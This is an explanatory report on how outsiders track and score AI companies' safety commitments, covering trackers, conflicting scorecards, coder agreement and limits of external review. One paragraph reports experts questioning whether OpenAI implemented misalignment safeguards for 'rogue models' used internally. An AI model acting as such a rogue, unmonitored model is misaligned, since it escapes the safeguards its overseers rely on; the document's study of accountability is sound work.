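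Gallagher sorts recent cases from Watchtower, The Midas Project's dashboard, by whether the company evaded, ignored or changed its rules. The Midas Project also asks companies for their side, as it did with Google over Deep Think. But a list of changes and violations omits the promises that companies kept, so nobody can calculate a compliance rate from it.

AI Lab Watch scored companies on their safety practices and listed their promises on another page. *AI companies' commitments*, a post announcing that page, says the page had no connection to the scorecard. The post also recommends that when a safety measure is costly and does little good unless every leading company adopts it, each company should commit to adopting it if the others do. Such a promise would be awkward to track because it could stay "not yet triggered" for years without anyone being at fault, so the post says companies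 should explain what assurance from their rivals would be enough.

The Future of Life Institute gives AI Lab Watch's last update as September 2025. Several companies have rewritten their frameworks since then, and a tracker that is no longer updated can miss the changes it was set up to record.

The scorecards can also disagree sharply. Both AI Lab Watch and Stelling and colleagues gave Google DeepMind 20%, but AI Lab Watch gave Meta 5% and Stelling and colleagues gave it 21%. Stelling and colleagues scored only the text of the frameworks, and Meta's was more explicit about how a model could cause a catastrophe. AI Lab Watch also considered what companies did.

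### Whether two coders would agree

Even people using the same rules disagree fairly often. Wang and colleagues' two scorers independently gave the same answer for 363 of 480 combinations of company and indicator, or 76%. Each answer was a yes or a no, and companies earned about 53% of the points. Two people answering "yes" at random at that rate would agree about half the time (0.53² + 0.47² ≈ 0.50), so the scorers were only about halfway between chance and perfect agreement.

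Coders would probably agree less often if they had seven statuses to choose from. They would likely agree that xAI broke its MASK limit, because the promise and the result are both numbers, but they might well disagree about OpenAI and Google.

Two people should code every promise separately, without first reading the company's reply, and publish both answers. Stelling and colleagues instead revised their scores until few disagreements remained. They published their reasoning for every score, which lets readers challenge it, but readers also need to know which scores the researchers were unsure about.

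### What only a reviewer with access can settle

Even with better coding, some statuses can't be settled without evidence that only the company has. A reviewer with access to dated test records could establish whether Google evaluated Deep Think before releasing it, and then change the status from "impossible to check" to "kept" or "breached". Similar records could show whether an unreleased model had crossed a threshold before a company rewrote its policy. If it had, "revised before the trigger" would be the wrong status.

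Security and internal use are just as hard to judge from outside. Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has...* (2026) reports that in July 2026 experts questioned whether OpenAI had properly implemented its misalignment safeguards for models in large-scale use inside the company. Reading the framework could help outsiders assess the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, which was partly about what the framework required, but it could not show them what safeguards OpenAI had built.

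A reviewer would also need the expertise and independence to judge quality, because a company can run every test it promised and still set its threshold too high to catch a dangerous model.

A researcher with full access to a firm's internal records might still be unable to tell whether a published commitment changed what the firm did. Minutes showing that managers delayed a launch because of the commitment would be excellent evidence that it did. Minutes that never mention the commitment would be weaker evidence that it had no effect, because people often follow a rule without writing that down.
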